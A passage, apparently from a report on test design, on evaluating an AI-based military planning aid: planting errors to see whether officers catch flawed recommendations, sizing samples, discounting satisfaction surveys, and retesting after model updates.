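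A reasonable compromise is to keep errors to about one in ten and report separately how officers handled the first error they met, before they had reason to be suspicious. Each officer provides only one such judgement, so detecting a 10-point rise would take 385 officers per group. A headquarters could collect more of these judgements by planting a few errors in its routine exercises over a year, with umpires ready to stop a flawed plan.

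The unaided group shows whether the errors are too obvious. If 95 per cent of officers working alone avoid a bridge that the file marks as collapsed, the test team learns little about the aid's reasons when aided officers reject its recommendation to use that bridge. The team also learns little if almost nobody can find the fault in the time allowed, even with the telephone. It should pilot the cases on unaided officers and keep mainly those that some get right and others get wrong.

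The number of different errors matters as much as the number of officers. If all 155 officers in a group see the same four wrong recommendations, the trial collects about 620 judgements but shows only how officers handle those four. One unusually convincing explanation could decide the result, however many officers took part. Palod and colleagues gave everyone the same four problems and drew another four at random from a larger set. A military trial could draw each officer's wrong recommendations from a pool of twenty or more and publish the results for each recommendation.

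### Surveys and stand-ins

A satisfaction survey should have no weight in the decision to pass or fail the aid. In both the exam and the convoy experiments, the display with the highest ratings was not the one that led to the best decisions. The Department of Defense manual also asks testers to evaluate user-friendliness and the user's confidence in the system, and a hurried test team could easily accept good marks on these instead of checking whether users notice errors, which is harder. The survey is still worth running because it is inexpensive, officers will answer it readily, and it can reveal that the print is too small or that nobody understands the term "critical assumption".

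Students and cadets are easier to recruit than staff officers, but testing them instead will bias the result in a direction nobody can predict. Experienced planners may see at once that an inspection done before a flood is worthless, but they may also be busier and more willing to accept a rationale that sounds like their training. Kahn and colleagues invited 529 West Point cadets to take part in their study, and the 236 who volunteered and completed the survey may have been more interested in AI than the rest. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other services and people further into their careers.

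Cadets could help to screen out bad displays first, so that officers, who are scarce, can be saved for the trial that decides the contract. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests that contracts might require the government to provide "typical end users", as clause 3 does. Without such a clause, the developer may test the aid on whoever is available.

### Courses of action with no agreed right answer

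Many planning problems have no agreed correct answer, and if the test team writes its own, the test will measure agreement with the team's preferences. The team can avoid this by planting factual errors in plans. For example, a plan that depends on a bridge listed as closed in the staff's own files is wrong regardless of anyone's preferences. For other cases, several planners can grade the courses of action independently, without seeing the aid's choice or its reasons, and the team can keep the cases on which nearly all of them agree.

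This remedy discards the cases that depend most on judgement, which is where rationales swayed people in the MIT Solve experiment. A display could therefore pass a test that asks about bridges and still mislead officers about the enemy's intentions.

The discarded cases are still useful for measuring persuasion. When graders consider two plans equally good, the team can toss a coin to decide which one the aid recommends, much as Herdagdelen and colleagues did with methods of analysis. If the aid had no influence, officers should choose the recommended plan about half the time. If they choose it 60 per cent of the time without reasons and 80 per cent with them, the reasons have added 20 percentage points on questions where they could not have improved the choice. The team has to take both recommendations, with their reasons, from repeated runs of the aid, so it can't use a case where the aid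 always recommends the same plan.

### Models that change after the test

Developers may update a language model several times during one contract. Newer models appeared before Marusich and colleagues had finished collecting data. They compared the newer models' predictions and explanations with those they had tested, and did not expect people to respond very differently. This is a reasonable guess, but comparing texts can't show how people will respond. An update can also change which recommendations are wrong. For example, a model might stop missing closed bridges but start misjudging river levels. Its accuracy could stay the same, but officers who had learned to check the bridges might not check the ford.

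The Department of Defense manual requires programme managers to set criteria for retesting a fielded system and to plan how they will monitor it for changes. It also requires a set of test data that the developer never sees. Although the manual excludes generative AI, all three rules suit a planning aid. After each update, the test team can run the new version on its reserved cases and compare the recommendations, the kinds of error and the facts cited in the reasons. This requires no officers and could take an afternoon. If the new version makes different kinds of error, or the display now shows three paragraphs of prose instead of a dated assumption, the team should repeat the trial with officers. It will need new cases, because officers may have heard about the old ones from colleagues.
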